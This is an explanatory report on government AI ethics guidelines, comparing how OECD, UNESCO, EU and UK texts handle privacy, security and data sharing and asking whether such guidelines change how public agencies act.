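# Ethics guidelines for AI in government: what they say about privacy, security and data sharing, and whether they change practice

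## What an ethics guideline for government AI is, and what it would mean for one to work

An ethics guideline for government AI is a published statement of values and recommended conduct for public bodies that buy, build or use artificial intelligence. It carries no legal penalty of its own. Governments and international organisations have issued many such guidelines since about 2017, and they mostly agree that public-sector AI should be fair, transparent, accountable and secure, that it should respect privacy, and that agencies should share data responsibly. Few people object to these principles, but there is disagreement about whether officials who read them act any differently.

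Companies also write AI principles, but governments have additional reasons to do so. A government holds data that people had no choice about handing over. They can't leave the tax system as they could a shop's loyalty scheme, and they can't claim unemployment benefit without disclosing their income. The government also uses this data to make decisions about benefits, taxes and policing, where a mistake can leave someone unable to pay their rent or bring police to their home. EU lawmakers made a similar point in *Recital 58* of the preamble to the AI Act, which says that people who apply for public assistance typically depend on it and are in a weak position towards the authority that grants it. Another reason is democratic accountability. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) derives accountability from the principle of democratic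 self-government, which would mean that officials owe citizens an account even of systems that work well.

### Guidelines, binding policies and statutes

A government's rules for its own AI range from ethics guidelines through binding policies to statutes. The practical difference between them is who can act when an agency ignores them.

Nobody can take an agency to court merely for ignoring an ethics guideline, but a journalist can write about it and a member of parliament can ask the minister to explain. This pressure sometimes works, but an agency can also wait for it to pass.

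A binding policy is an internal government instruction that agencies must follow, typically issued by a finance ministry or a central digital office. That office can refuse funding or approval, or order an agency to switch a system off. People harmed by a system usually cannot rely on the policy in court, so enforcement depends on one part of government being willing to discipline another.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Courts can enforce it, often a regulator can too, and people outside government can start the enforcement process. But it can be years before a statute binds anyone. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024, but the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as public benefits apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Late technical standards were one reason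 for the delay.

Some texts fit none of these descriptions neatly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has a legal duty to write a code on data sharing. Privacy Laws & Business' *Take care before you share* (2019), published while the code was still a draft, explained that a court must take account of the code where it seems relevant. That gives the code more weight than a guideline but less than a statute. The wording also varies in strength within the summary of the ICO's *Data Sharing Code of Practice*: organisations "must" comply with data protection law, the regulator "recommends" assessing the risks in a particular way, and a written agreement is "good practice". Readers therefore can't tell from the title how binding each statement is.

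*Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), a review of 54 national and international AI declarations, distinguishes three kinds of ethics. Declarative ethics lists values without legislation, an oversight body or a duty to report. Most of the 54 fall into this group. Procedural ethics adds a tool or process, such as an impact assessment, but no legal sanction. Institutionalised ethics has binding law, a body with power to enforce it, and consequences such as the AI Act's fines, which reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. The boundaries are rough. The review classes Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment as procedural, together with purely voluntary tools, although Canadian federal departments have to complete it. The categories are also based only on the text. Because an agency may neglect an enforceable rule for years and a conscientious official may follow an unenforceable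 one, they can at best predict a guideline's effects.

Somebody also has to check what agencies do. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* examined 16 guideline documents for public-sector AI and found that some of them describe what amounts to auditing, but leave unclear what entitles the auditors to look and what the audit is for.

### Privacy, security and data sharing

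Guidelines tend to list privacy, security and data sharing together, but they are different issues. Privacy concerns what an organisation does with information about people, even when only authorised staff see it. Security concerns preventing anyone from reading, changing or destroying information without permission. *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy*, from the US standards agency NIST, treats the two as separate disciplines that overlap, because controlling access to data protects privacy, but an organisation can also create privacy risks through its own ordinary use of data, without any breach. For example, a benefits agency with flawless security could still obtain everyone's tax returns and read them. Data sharing, which means passing data from one body to another, raises both privacy and security questions, as well as the question of who is responsible for the data afterwards.

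An agency using AI has to secure both the data it stores and the model it trains. Machine learning makes the familiar problem of securing stored data harder, because technical teams copy large datasets out of their original systems and keep them in several places and formats, sometimes with suppliers. In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, the ICO therefore tells teams to record every movement of personal data and to delete intermediate files as soon as they can.

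Training produces a model, which is software that turns the details of a new case into a prediction. A model can leak information about the people in its training data. In a model inversion attack, someone who already knows a little about one of those people works out more by studying the model's outputs. Researchers showed that an attacker could send random face images to a facial recognition system and use the names and confidence scores it returned to rebuild pictures of the people in the training data. According to the ICO, human reviewers matched the rebuilt faces to the right people with 95% accuracy.

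In a membership inference attack, an outsider learns only whether a person's record was in the training data. The attack works because models tend to return unusually high confidence for people whose records they were trained on. If an agency trained its model on people it had investigated for fraud, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they were investigated. Withholding the confidence scores would help, but case handlers may need them to judge how far to trust a prediction. Some kinds of model also contain actual training records, so an agency that gives a supplier such a model has given it some of the data.

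People can also manipulate a model by altering an input so that the model reliably gets it wrong. Stickers on a stop sign can make an image recogniser misidentify it. A fraud ring that worked out which details raise a claim's score could try something similar. The ICO points out that such an attack may involve no unauthorised use of personal data. So an agency could meet its data protection duties and still run a model that outsiders can fool.

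### An invented case: tax records for a fraud model

Suppose a UK benefits agency believes that some claimants hide earnings. The agency asks the tax authority for ten years of tax records on every adult, to train a model that scores new claims for the risk of fraud. Staff will investigate the claims with the highest scores.

The request falls under purpose limitation, the rule that limits how an organisation can reuse personal data it collected for something else. The tax authority collected these records to assess tax. Under the ordinary test, which the ICO sets out in *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, it would have to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect them, and what safeguards exist. One can argue this either way. Both uses concern income and protect public money, but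 a taxpayer who has never claimed a benefit would hardly expect their data to be used in a fraud model, and a wrong flag can interrupt a family's income.

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK law now treats certain reuses of data as compatible automatically. This limits the need for the contextual assessment in the EU's version of the law, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. One of these reuses is whatever is necessary to detect, investigate or prevent crime, and the regulator's guidance, the ICO's *Crime compatibility condition*, includes fraud against organisations. But the guidance's example is a company checking one employee's sign-in record after an allegation of assault. Handing over a whole population's earnings data to train a model is much harder to defend as "necessary". Some overpayments also come from honest mistakes, which are not crimes.

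Even if the purpose is compatible, the two bodies still need a lawful basis for the sharing, meaning one of the grounds on which the law permits the use of personal data. A public authority that needs to handle criminal offence data as part of its tasks cannot use the most obvious basis, "recognised legitimate interest", and needs another.

Under the next principle, data minimisation, the agency may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A request for ten years of records on every adult suggests that nobody has worked out what the model needs. Two years of earnings for current claimants might be enough. The ICO accepts that more data usually makes a model more accurate, but if a model can be accurate enough with fewer people or fewer details about each, the agency must use fewer. It may not collect a field just in case it proves useful, even if the field later turns out to predict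 fraud. One technical alternative is federated learning, in which each body trains a model on its own records and they combine only the learned patterns, although these can still reveal something about individuals.

Before any of this starts, the agency must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of the privacy risks of a planned use of personal data. UK law requires a DPIA where high risk is likely. This project meets several of the triggers in the ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA?*, including large-scale profiling, matching data from different sources, and decisions about access to a benefit that rely to any extent on automation. The ICO's formal list of high-risk operations gives fraud prevention as an example of data matching. The ICO's *Data protection impact assessments* says the assessment has to describe the processing, test whether it is necessary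 and proportionate, identify the risks to individuals and set out measures against them. If the agency cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it begins.

In a data sharing agreement, the two bodies write down who gives what data to whom, for what use and under what safeguards. Here it would list the exact fields, the staff who may open them, the deletion date, and the person who handles taxpayers' requests to see their own data. An agreement is not compulsory, but the ICO's *Data sharing agreements* calls it good practice and lets government departments use a memorandum of understanding instead. An agreement gives no immunity if the sharing breaks the law, but the ICO will take it into account when someone complains.

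An agency in an EU country would also have to prepare for the AI Act. The European Commission classes a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk under the Act, even if a human case handler takes over after the flag. The Commission reasons that the flag already determines who faces extra scrutiny, delay or suspension.

### Three levels of change

Suppose the benefits agency has also adopted an ethics guideline with the usual promises on privacy, security and data sharing. Whether the guideline "works" depends on the standard used. The weakest standard requires only that the document exists, a stronger one that staff follow a procedure, and a still stronger one that a decision comes out differently.

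Evidence that a document exists is easy to get. For example, an agency may have published the data protection impact assessment for its fraud model, or be able to produce its signed agreement with the tax authority. An outsider can sometimes check this in an afternoon. But the documents prove little about what the agency did, since someone could have written both after the records were transferred.

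Showing that staff followed the procedure requires dates and logs from inside the agency. The DPIA should predate the first transfer. The fields received should match those in the agreement, and logs should show who opened them and when the agency deleted them. The ICO's *Risks and data protection impact assessments (DPIA)* lists questions for auditors, such as whether the data protection officer, an organisation's in-house adviser on data protection law, believes that colleagues took the advice into account. Auditors also check that the results of the DPIA reached the project plan. For the tax records, the ICO's *Data minimisation* adds a review of relevance at each stage before launch and confirmation that the team has removed any data it did not need.

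A guideline changes a decision when it leads the agency to treat records or a claimant differently than it otherwise would have. The agency might train the model on two years of claimants' earnings and exclude everyone else's, or it might drop the project. A caseworker might keep paying a flagged claimant until someone has checked the claim, instead of suspending payment first. Showing such a change requires comparing the project plan before and after the data protection impact assessment, the rate of suspensions before and after a new instruction, or the agency's conduct with that of a similar agency that never adopted the guideline. A plan that is unchanged after review may indicate symbolic compliance, which means producing the required document without changing the decision it was meant to inform. But the plan may have been sound from the start, so it helps to know whether anyone objected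 and how the agency dealt with the objection.

It is harder still to show that the guideline caused a changed decision. The agency may have cut its request because the statute on data minimisation required it to, or because a newspaper had found out, and in either case the guideline may have had no effect. Minutes in which officials give the guideline as their reason would be better evidence than the change alone. But a search for altered projects will undercount guidelines' early effects, because an official who reads the guideline and decides never to ask for the tax records leaves no project file.

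## How the guidelines spread and what they say about privacy, security and data sharing

Most of the early AI guidelines appeared within about three years. The Obama White House published a report on the future of AI in 2016, companies such as Google and SAP released principles in 2018, and by April 2019 researchers had found 84 such documents. Governments then agreed on common texts through international organisations. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many also wrote guidance for their own staff on generative AI, which produces text and images. The 2019 surveys are old, but people still cite them as evidence that everybody agrees on privacy, so it is worth checking what they counted.

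### What the surveys counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, looked for AI guidelines by checking web pages that collected links to AI principles, searching Google for six phrases and following up citations. They labelled the passages that expressed a value in 84 documents and grouped the labels into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. Privacy appeared in 47 (56%), often without a definition.

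The survey groups security with safety, harm and prevention under "non-maleficence", the duty to do no harm, which 60 of the 84 documents mention, so it gives no separate figure for security. Some documents call for fair access to data, which the survey counts under justice, but data sharing is not one of its eleven principles. Only 10 documents address the public sector in particular, although government agencies wrote 18 and intergovernmental bodies wrote 8. The search covered five European languages and found no documents from individual African or South American countries.

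*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 guidelines and found privacy in 17 (81%) and safety or cybersecurity in 15. The larger survey, from the same year, found privacy in 56%. The choice of documents probably explains much of the gap, because Hagendorff looked for comprehensive texts with international influence and left out most national ones. A tick for privacy can also mean very different things, since Microsoft's 75-word list of principles gets the same tick as a document of more than 108,000 words from the engineering association IEEE.

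Neither survey was about government's own AI. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* focused more closely on it. The paper started with 172 documents in an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, and selected those written for the public sector or issued by it. It excluded texts aimed at all developers and texts about a single sector, which left 16. These include Canada's directive on automated decisions, so the sample mixes binding policy with guidelines. Most documents counted as AI ethics guidelines, then, were not written as instructions for government agencies.

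Saheb (2024), in *Mapping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape*, used software to find words that tend to occur together in 57 English-language policy documents from 24 countries, all taken from an OECD database. The software produced 19 topics, which Saheb sorted into six themes. One theme is the protection of personal data, much of which concerns informed consent. Consent is poorly suited to protecting tax records, because people have to hand them over anyway. The documents also cover driverless cars and targeted advertising, and finding recurring words doesn't show whether a document requires something or only mentions it.

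The newest count comes from the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), which asked member countries' governments about the AI rules and controls they had in 2023 and 2024. All 36 countries that took part had some. Thirty used soft approaches such as guidelines and ethical principles, 25 used formal requirements, and 19 used both, so 11 used soft approaches alone. The United States and Germany did not take part, and the governments were reporting on themselves.

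Of the 36 governments, 27 had ethics guidelines for generative AI, but only 13 had standards to protect the security and privacy of the data that staff put into the tools. At least 14 governments therefore had guidelines but no such standards. Only 14 of the 36 required a risk assessment before an AI system went into use, and 11 audited systems afterwards. The OECD warns that rules without such controls may remain symbolic.

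### Three international texts

Three documents from these years have had unusually wide reach: the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the guidelines of an expert group that the European Commission appointed.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers adopted it in May 2019 and revised it in 2024, and the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse it, including the EU. It is addressed to "AI actors", which include any organisation that deploys or operates AI, such as the benefits agency with the fraud model.

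The OECD's AI principles list "privacy and data protection" among the values that AI actors should respect, alongside individual autonomy and diversity. AI actors should also put safeguards in place that suit the context and the state of the art. The principles don't mention collecting less data or using it only for its original purpose. The OECD wrote them to complement its existing privacy standards, which date back to 1980 and include a rule on purpose, but an official who reads only the AI principles won't find it.

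The 2024 revision added safeguards against "uses outside of intended purpose", but this refers to the purpose of the AI system, whereas purpose limitation concerns the purpose for which the data was collected. A fraud model trained on ten years of tax records could do what its designers intended without triggering the clause, even if the records were collected for a different purpose.

The OECD says AI systems should be secure throughout their life and should not pose "unreasonable" risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The clause does not specify who judges what is reasonable. In the half of the text addressed to governments, the OECD says they should consider promoting mechanisms such as data trusts, which are bodies that look after data for others and decide who may use it. These mechanisms are meant to support data sharing that is safe, fair, legal and ethical,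 and the sentence places no other limits on sharing.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is longer and more specific. According to UNESCO, all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. States apply it voluntarily, but the Polish National Commission for UNESCO notes that they must report regularly on what they have done. The Recommendation addresses states both as users of AI and as lawmakers.

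UNESCO wants states to protect privacy throughout the life of an AI system and to assess privacy risks. Digital Watch notes that UNESCO also wants people to have control over their personal data and rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Those bans are among the most concrete provisions in the three texts. On security, UNESCO covers both accidental harm and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. It adds that systems become safer when developers have access to good data through arrangements that protect privacy.

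Under the chapter on data policy, states should fully secure sensitive personal data and also promote open data, including open repositories of data that public bodies hold. These aims are easy to reconcile for bus timetables but harder for health or earnings records with the names removed, because someone may still be able to identify the people in them. The text leaves each state to decide how to balance the two aims in such cases.

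The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with seven requirements. The group put security under technical robustness and distinguished attacks on the data, the model and the infrastructure around them. The requirement that covers privacy and "data governance" is the closest to an office procedure. It says that an organisation should have protocols setting out who can access data and in what circumstances, and that only qualified staff who need a person's data should see it. Because this rule is written for "any given organisation", it would help the benefits agency decide which analysts may open the tax records, but not whether the tax authority should share them.

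All three texts treat privacy and security as duties that last from a system's design to its retirement. None of them specifies whether the benefits agency may have two years of records or ten, who has to approve the transfer, or what happens if nobody does.

They also don't settle what an agency should do when two of the values conflict. Jobin and colleagues noticed one such conflict across their 84 documents, between calls for larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias and calls for people to have more control over their own data. If the fraud model wrongly flags recent immigrants more often than other claimants, the obvious fix is to collect more information about recent immigrants, who may reasonably not want the agency to have it. The EU group comes closest to an answer. It tells organisations to reason openly about such trade-offs, to record them, and not to go ahead with a system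 in its current form if no trade-off is ethically acceptable. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the organisation that wants the system to decide what is acceptable.

### Five governments and the same words

The international texts were meant to give countries common ground. Probasco and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*, tested how common it was. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and their title refers to a character in the film *The Princess Bride* who doubts that a companion's favourite word means what he thinks it means. They compared national texts from Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the US, all of which adhere to the OECD principles. All five use the words "privacy" and "security", and all five treat security as a matter of managing risk. Beyond that,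 the contents differ:

| Government | Kind of text | Limits data to what is needed | Puts intellectual property with privacy | Ties privacy to rights and freedoms | Covers attacks or unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Voluntary principles | No | No | No | Yes |
| Canada | Binding directive and guiding principles | No | No | No | No |
| Japan | Voluntary principles and guidelines | No | No | Yes | No |
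| UK | Regulator's guidance on a statute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| US | Executive order and budget office guidance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the British text names data minimisation, and only the American ones mention intellectual property in connection with privacy. A supplier's promise to "protect privacy" would therefore mean rather different things depending on the government.

A "no" in the table means only that the point is missing from the texts that Probasco and Curlee chose. Canada's directive, for example, builds on the country's Privacy Act. The British text is guidance on data protection law, so it includes data minimisation because the statute does. Some of the variation therefore comes from comparing different kinds of document. Probasco and Curlee see no deep disagreement between the five, but they expect trouble later, when each country builds detailed rules on its own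 interpretation of the word.

They also found a Canadian passage that both encourages and restricts sharing. The government promises to be as open as it can by sharing source code and training data, while protecting personal information and national security. These aims conflict when a model is trained on claimants' files, because the training data is itself personal information. The passage requires a department to weigh the two aims but doesn't specify which takes priority.

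### The argument that guidelines are declarative

Vague wording is part of a broader complaint: that such texts state values and change little. Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, asks whether guidelines affect decisions in AI and answers, "No, most often not." One can lay out the argument like this:

1. Ethics has no means of enforcing its own demands.
2. The principles are too abstract to tell anyone what to build.
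3. The people who build AI have incentives that pull the other way.
4. So guidelines rarely change what those people do.
5. Guidelines also make binding law less likely, because they suggest that nobody needs it.

The claim about enforcement is true by definition. Hagendorff grants that people who ignore a guideline may damage their reputation or lose membership of a professional body, but considers these penalties too weak to matter much.

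There is good evidence for the claim about abstraction. Only two of the 21 guidelines contained any technical explanation, and even those had little. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, made a related point in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) by comparing AI with medicine. Doctors also work from broad principles, but their profession has had a long time to turn them into standards, training and settled cases, and AI developers have no such body of practice. Hagendorff's example of a better approach is a standard datasheet that accompanies a dataset and records who collected it, how and why. For the tax records, the purpose would be listed as "to assess tax". A guideline that required the datasheet would make the data team aware of the purpose problem on the first day, while one that only mentioned "privacy" would not.

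The point about incentives was written about companies. Hagendorff describes firms in a hurry to make money from AI, whose engineers have neither the training nor the standing to raise ethical concerns. Mittelstadt adds that doctors owe a duty to their patients and face legal and professional sanctions, while AI developers mostly owe theirs to an employer. This is only partly true of government, where officials have duties to the public, and courts and auditors can examine their work. But an agency with a target for cutting fraud also has an incentive to collect more data, and it may well buy its model from one of the firms Hagendorff describes.

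Hagendorff concludes that guidelines rarely change conduct. The argument is mainly theoretical, with some support from an experiment in which reading a code of ethics made no detectable difference to developers' answers. The conclusion is a reasonable prediction about public agencies, but it isn't based on observing them.

The last claim, that guidelines hold back law, also fits industry best. A company that publishes principles may hope to persuade legislators not to regulate it. A government has no need to persuade itself, although a minister can still cite a guideline against an opposition that wants a bill. The EU legislated after its expert group reported, so guidelines do not always prevent law. It is much harder to know whether they delay it, because nobody can observe what the same parliament would have done without them.

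### What guidelines might do without enforcement

Defenders of soft law, meaning rules without legal force, can accept most of this but reply that the critics overlook how a guideline may matter through what people later build from it.

Guidelines may lead to legislation. UNESCO says that ethical values can help states develop legal norms, and that states should promote its principles through new legislation where necessary. Probasco and Curlee likewise call national guidance a precedent or a stopgap where formal agreements are missing. The EU AI Act is a clear example of guidelines shaping law. Its preamble recalls the expert group's principles, and its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Guidelines can also become binding policy. The OECD reports that Australia piloted an impact assessment based on its voluntary ethics principles with 21 volunteer agencies in 2024, and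 made the assessment compulsory for certain uses in late 2025.

On privacy, though, the law largely came before the guidelines. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, before any of the three international texts, and the principles of data minimisation and purpose limitation are older still. Saheb found that the regulation shapes how government documents discuss personal data, and the OECD notes that many countries' AI controls come from data protection frameworks. Guidelines may well have helped bring about laws on transparency or high-risk AI, but on the privacy of personal data they mostly repeat, in softer language, what the law in many countries already required.

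A second reply is that guidelines give governments a shared vocabulary. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called its principles a global reference point that helps national policies to work together. A common definition of "AI system" does help, since two governments can't compare their rules until they know that the rules cover the same things. The claim is weaker for "privacy" and "security", as the five-country comparison shows. Specialists within one country may also use the same terms differently. An OECD report on AI and privacy includes a table of key concepts that mean different things to the AI and privacy policy communities. The guidelines perhaps supply something closer to a list of topics. Such a list has some value, because having to write something under "privacy" at least reminds an agency of the topic.

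The reply most relevant to daily work is that a guideline gives staff grounds to object. A junior analyst who thinks a request for tax records goes too far can cite a sentence the head of the agency has signed, which is easier than relying on a personal opinion. The argument is plausible, but the best-known example doesn't quite support it. Hagendorff notes that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI contract, after employees protested, and that fear for the company's reputation may have played a part. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, just after telling staff it would not renew the contract. The employees had therefore objected without the principles, and their protest helped produce them. A better test would be a case in which an official cited an existing guideline and the project changed.

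### UNESCO's trial of its Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO has tried to make its recommendation usable by turning it into a set of questions, the Ethical Impact Assessment. A team first describes the project's purpose, identifies who is responsible for it and considers whether automating the task is a good idea. The team then works through the principles, including privacy and data protection, security and human oversight. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that this usually takes one or two sessions of about half a day, with people from different roles taking part.

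UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a public innovation laboratory at a Chilean university, piloted the method in three countries. The city government of Bogotá applied it to Chatico, a chatbot that answers residents' questions about city services. In Peru, five public bodies tried it on systems for agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education. In Paraguay, a private firm called Excelsis tested it on a chatbot for company data.

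The sessions in Bogotá raised questions about how the city managed residents' data and whether it oversaw the chatbot sufficiently. The Peruvian bodies concluded that the method had to be flexible enough for very different systems, and the Paraguayan trial exposed gaps between the questions and national regulation. Participants said the exercise started new conversations about responsible AI in their organisations, and several called it transformative. This gives some support to the idea that a text can help staff raise concerns, at least when someone sets aside time to discuss it.

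This support is weak, however, because it rests on what participants said about their own experience, in a short case study that Apolitical produced with AI assistance. The published record does not show what any of the institutions changed afterwards, so it is unclear whether Bogotá, for example, tightened its handling of residents' data. The clearest documented change was to the questionnaire itself. Teams asked for plainer language, an interactive online version and modules that let them concentrate on the most relevant topics, and UNESCO says it is using these suggestions to revise the tool.

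## United Kingdom: national ethics guidance and council staff who use public chatbots

The UK's ethics guidelines for AI are fairly concrete, although critics complain that ethics guidelines in general are too abstract to tell anyone what to do. The two main texts come from the Government Digital Service, the office that sets technology standards for central government. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (February 2025) gives general advice on using AI, including chatbots. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), updated on 18 December 2025, covers any public-sector project that involves data or AI. Both address the whole public sector, including councils, although councils are separately elected bodies and their staff are not civil servants. The UK is therefore a good place to check whether detailed guidance reaches the people who handle the data, and the limited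 evidence from councils is discouraging.

### What the framework adds to the law

The framework dates from 2016 and had its last major revision in 2020. Until the latest update, its principles were transparency, accountability and fairness. Privacy was not among them, although teams already had to obey privacy law. According to the Government Digital Service's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), the new edition adds privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability, and draws on feedback from more than 100 users across government.

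Many of the "musts" in the new edition restate duties that would bind a team if the framework didn't exist. The "shoulds" are mostly the framework's own contribution. The main ones on privacy and safety, with the related equality duty, are:

| Subject | What a team must do under existing law | What a team should do under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Complete a DPIA before any use of personal data that is likely to be high-risk | Publish the DPIA |
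| Amount of data | Use only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose | List every field, the reason for it and the effect of leaving it out; consider artificial or anonymised data |
| Informing people | Provide a privacy notice that covers the purpose, the retention period, any sharing and people's rights | Make sure that the use would surprise nobody |
| AI models | Check that any personal data behind a model complied with the law, even if a supplier built the model | Treat every model trained on data about people as though it contained personal data |
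| Equality | Consider the effects on groups that the Equality Act protects | Publish the equality assessment |
| Data sharing | Have a lawful basis | Put security, deletion and people's rights into the sharing agreement |
| Security and safety | Protect the personal data it holds | Test how the system could fail; decide in advance who investigates a breach and who tells the people affected |

The framework doesn't clearly separate legal duties from other guidance. Its privacy section ends with a list of recommended actions, headed "Your team should", that includes carrying out a DPIA, minimising data and having a lawful basis for sharing. Someone who read only that list could mistake legal duties for advice. Elsewhere, the framework uses "must" for some duties without citing a statute. For example, a team must name a senior official who answers for the project and record who has access to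 the data and why. Other "musts" come from binding government policy, such as the rule that central departments publish details of certain tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

The advice on consent is also confusing. In one passage, the Government Digital Service lists informed consent as a principle of data protection law and tells teams to describe a project plainly so that people can consent to it. Later, it explains that consent is rarely a valid basis for public services, where people have little real choice. The later passage is the better guide. A team that read only the earlier one might spend weeks on a consent form when it needed a different legal basis to use the data.

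The safety section covers accuracy, reliability and human control as well as security. It focuses particularly on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips false records or labels into the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Teams should restrict access to the data, check where a bought model came from and watch for sudden drops in performance. They should not use a system if they can't make it safe enough for its intended use. This instruction is clear, but it leaves each team to decide what counts as safe enough.

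### A data sharing project worked through the guidance

Teams that build AI should also fill in the Data and AI Ethics Self-Assessment Tool. They use it to identify risks and record their decisions, keep it with the project's other papers, and update it as the project changes. The UK government's *Data Ethics Framework* (2020) already had a scale on which teams scored themselves. The instructions do not tell teams to send the completed tool to anyone for approval, so the people who want the project also assess it unless their organisation adds its own reviewer.

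Suppose a council wants to forecast how many children in each area will need special educational needs support over the next five years. It asks the local NHS trust for the health records of every child under five, and plans to train a model on these combined with its own records from nurseries and social care.

The team first records the purpose and the public benefit. The purpose is to plan school places, and planners need numbers for each area, not names. If a manager later asks for a list of the individual children most likely to need support, the written record makes it hard to deny that this is a different purpose.

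Next the team lists each field it wants. It will probably keep age and diagnosis and drop health visitors' free-text notes, because nobody can say how the notes would improve the forecast. It may ask for a district instead of a full postcode. The request is now much smaller than the council first planned.

The team can base the transfer on the ten principles in the Government Digital Service's *Securing personal data across government* (2026). The Service tested them on real exchanges between large public bodies, including the tax authority and the benefits department. One principle covers the identifiers that link records. The NHS trust and the council could replace names and NHS numbers with matching codes, so that the analysts can join the two datasets without seeing who the children are. Other principles require a named owner for each dataset, equivalent security at any supplier and a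 plan for handling incidents. The sharing agreement sets a deletion date. The team also needs a DPIA before transferring any records, because the project combines children's health data on a large scale.

A harder problem is that the forecast may undercount children from ethnic groups whose needs tend to go undiagnosed. The council can check this only if it knows the children's ethnicity, which makes the dataset more sensitive. The Government Digital Service uses nearly the same example in its advice on trade-offs, and suggests consulting the communities affected, checking legal and human rights frameworks, weighing necessity and proportionality, deliberating inclusively, and monitoring what happens afterwards. The council might consult a parents' group and then compromise by letting two analysts use ethnicity data to compare the model's errors between ethnic groups, without giving that data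 to the model.

If the parents object and the council's equality officer insists, the advice, like the EU expert group's guidelines, leaves the decision to the organisation that wants the system, here presumably to the senior official responsible for the project. The guidance can make this official consider the conflict and record a reason, which has some value. But most of the practical improvement in this example came from the list of fields, a method for complying with data minimisation law that already applied.

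### "Trust by Design"

In its roadmap for digital government, the Government Digital Service said it would introduce a "Trust by Design" approach from March 2026 to give public bodies the confidence and knowledge to share data securely. In July 2026 the roadmap still listed this as planned work. The Government Digital Service described the approach in a single sentence, without specifying what it would require, who would have to follow it or how it would differ from the ten security principles.

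Related work did go ahead in January 2026, when the office published draft principles for the design of data sharing systems in the Government Digital Service's *GDS Data Architecture* (2026). They include sharing data transparently and securing it in proportion to the risk. The Government Digital Service's *Frameworks for data use* reports that in March 2026 the government expanded data sharing under the Digital Economy Act, partly to identify vulnerable people sooner, and set up a specialist team to protect personal data after a series of breaches. Data protection law applied to this sharing throughout. Still, the government widened sharing on time, while the approach meant to make sharing trustworthy was delayed.

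### The rule on public chatbots

Most of the Playbook's ten principles are general, such as knowing AI's limitations and keeping meaningful human control, but its rule on public chatbots is much more specific. Staff must not enter official information into a public AI application unless the government has published it or cleared it for publication, so they could not enter a social worker's notes about a child.

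The Government Digital Service's reason is that an organisation can't easily control what its staff type into a public website, and the company behind the site may keep the text. When the Playbook was published, for example, OpenAI used what people typed into the ChatGPT website to improve its models unless they opted out. Pasting in case notes therefore amounts to sharing data with a company on the website's standard terms, without a data sharing agreement.

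An organisation can use the same technology more safely by connecting a model to its own software, which can filter out personal details and log each request, or by running a model on computers it controls. Both options require money and specialist staff. The Playbook acknowledges that an organisation using public tools has to rely on educating its users.

The Playbook carries no penalty of its own, but it may have some indirect legal weight. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, argues that the Playbook sets the government's own standards for its conduct and is relevant when applying equality, human rights and data protection law to government AI. The opinion is an argument by lawyers for one side, not a court ruling.

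They then compared the Playbook with two tools that the Home Office uses for asylum claims. One summarises applicants' interviews about why they fled, and the other searches information about their countries. In the pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate. Caseworkers had no links from the summaries back to the interviews, and applicants neither saw the summaries nor knew that AI had written them. The lawyers also found no published DPIA. They concluded that the Home Office was departing from the Playbook in significant respects, or that there were serious concerns that it was. They used only public information, so the department may have done unpublished checks. But under the Playbook, departments are meant to be open, so not publishing them would itself be a departure.

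### What the interviews found in councils

In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) studied practice outside central government. The team, from the universities of Sheffield and Oxford, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and technical specialists online between June and August 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes each, and grouped the answers into themes. Their case study was support for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where councils have strict legal duties and little money, and a poor decision can affect a child for years.

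Several participants described shadow use, in which staff use AI tools that their organisation has not approved or does not know about. They said council staff were using ChatGPT "secretly," "unsafely," or "unethically", and putting sensitive case notes into it. By then, the Playbook had been out for several months, and central government had also told civil servants in 2024 never to put personal data into such tools. Participants who worked on special educational needs raised this problem more often than any other.

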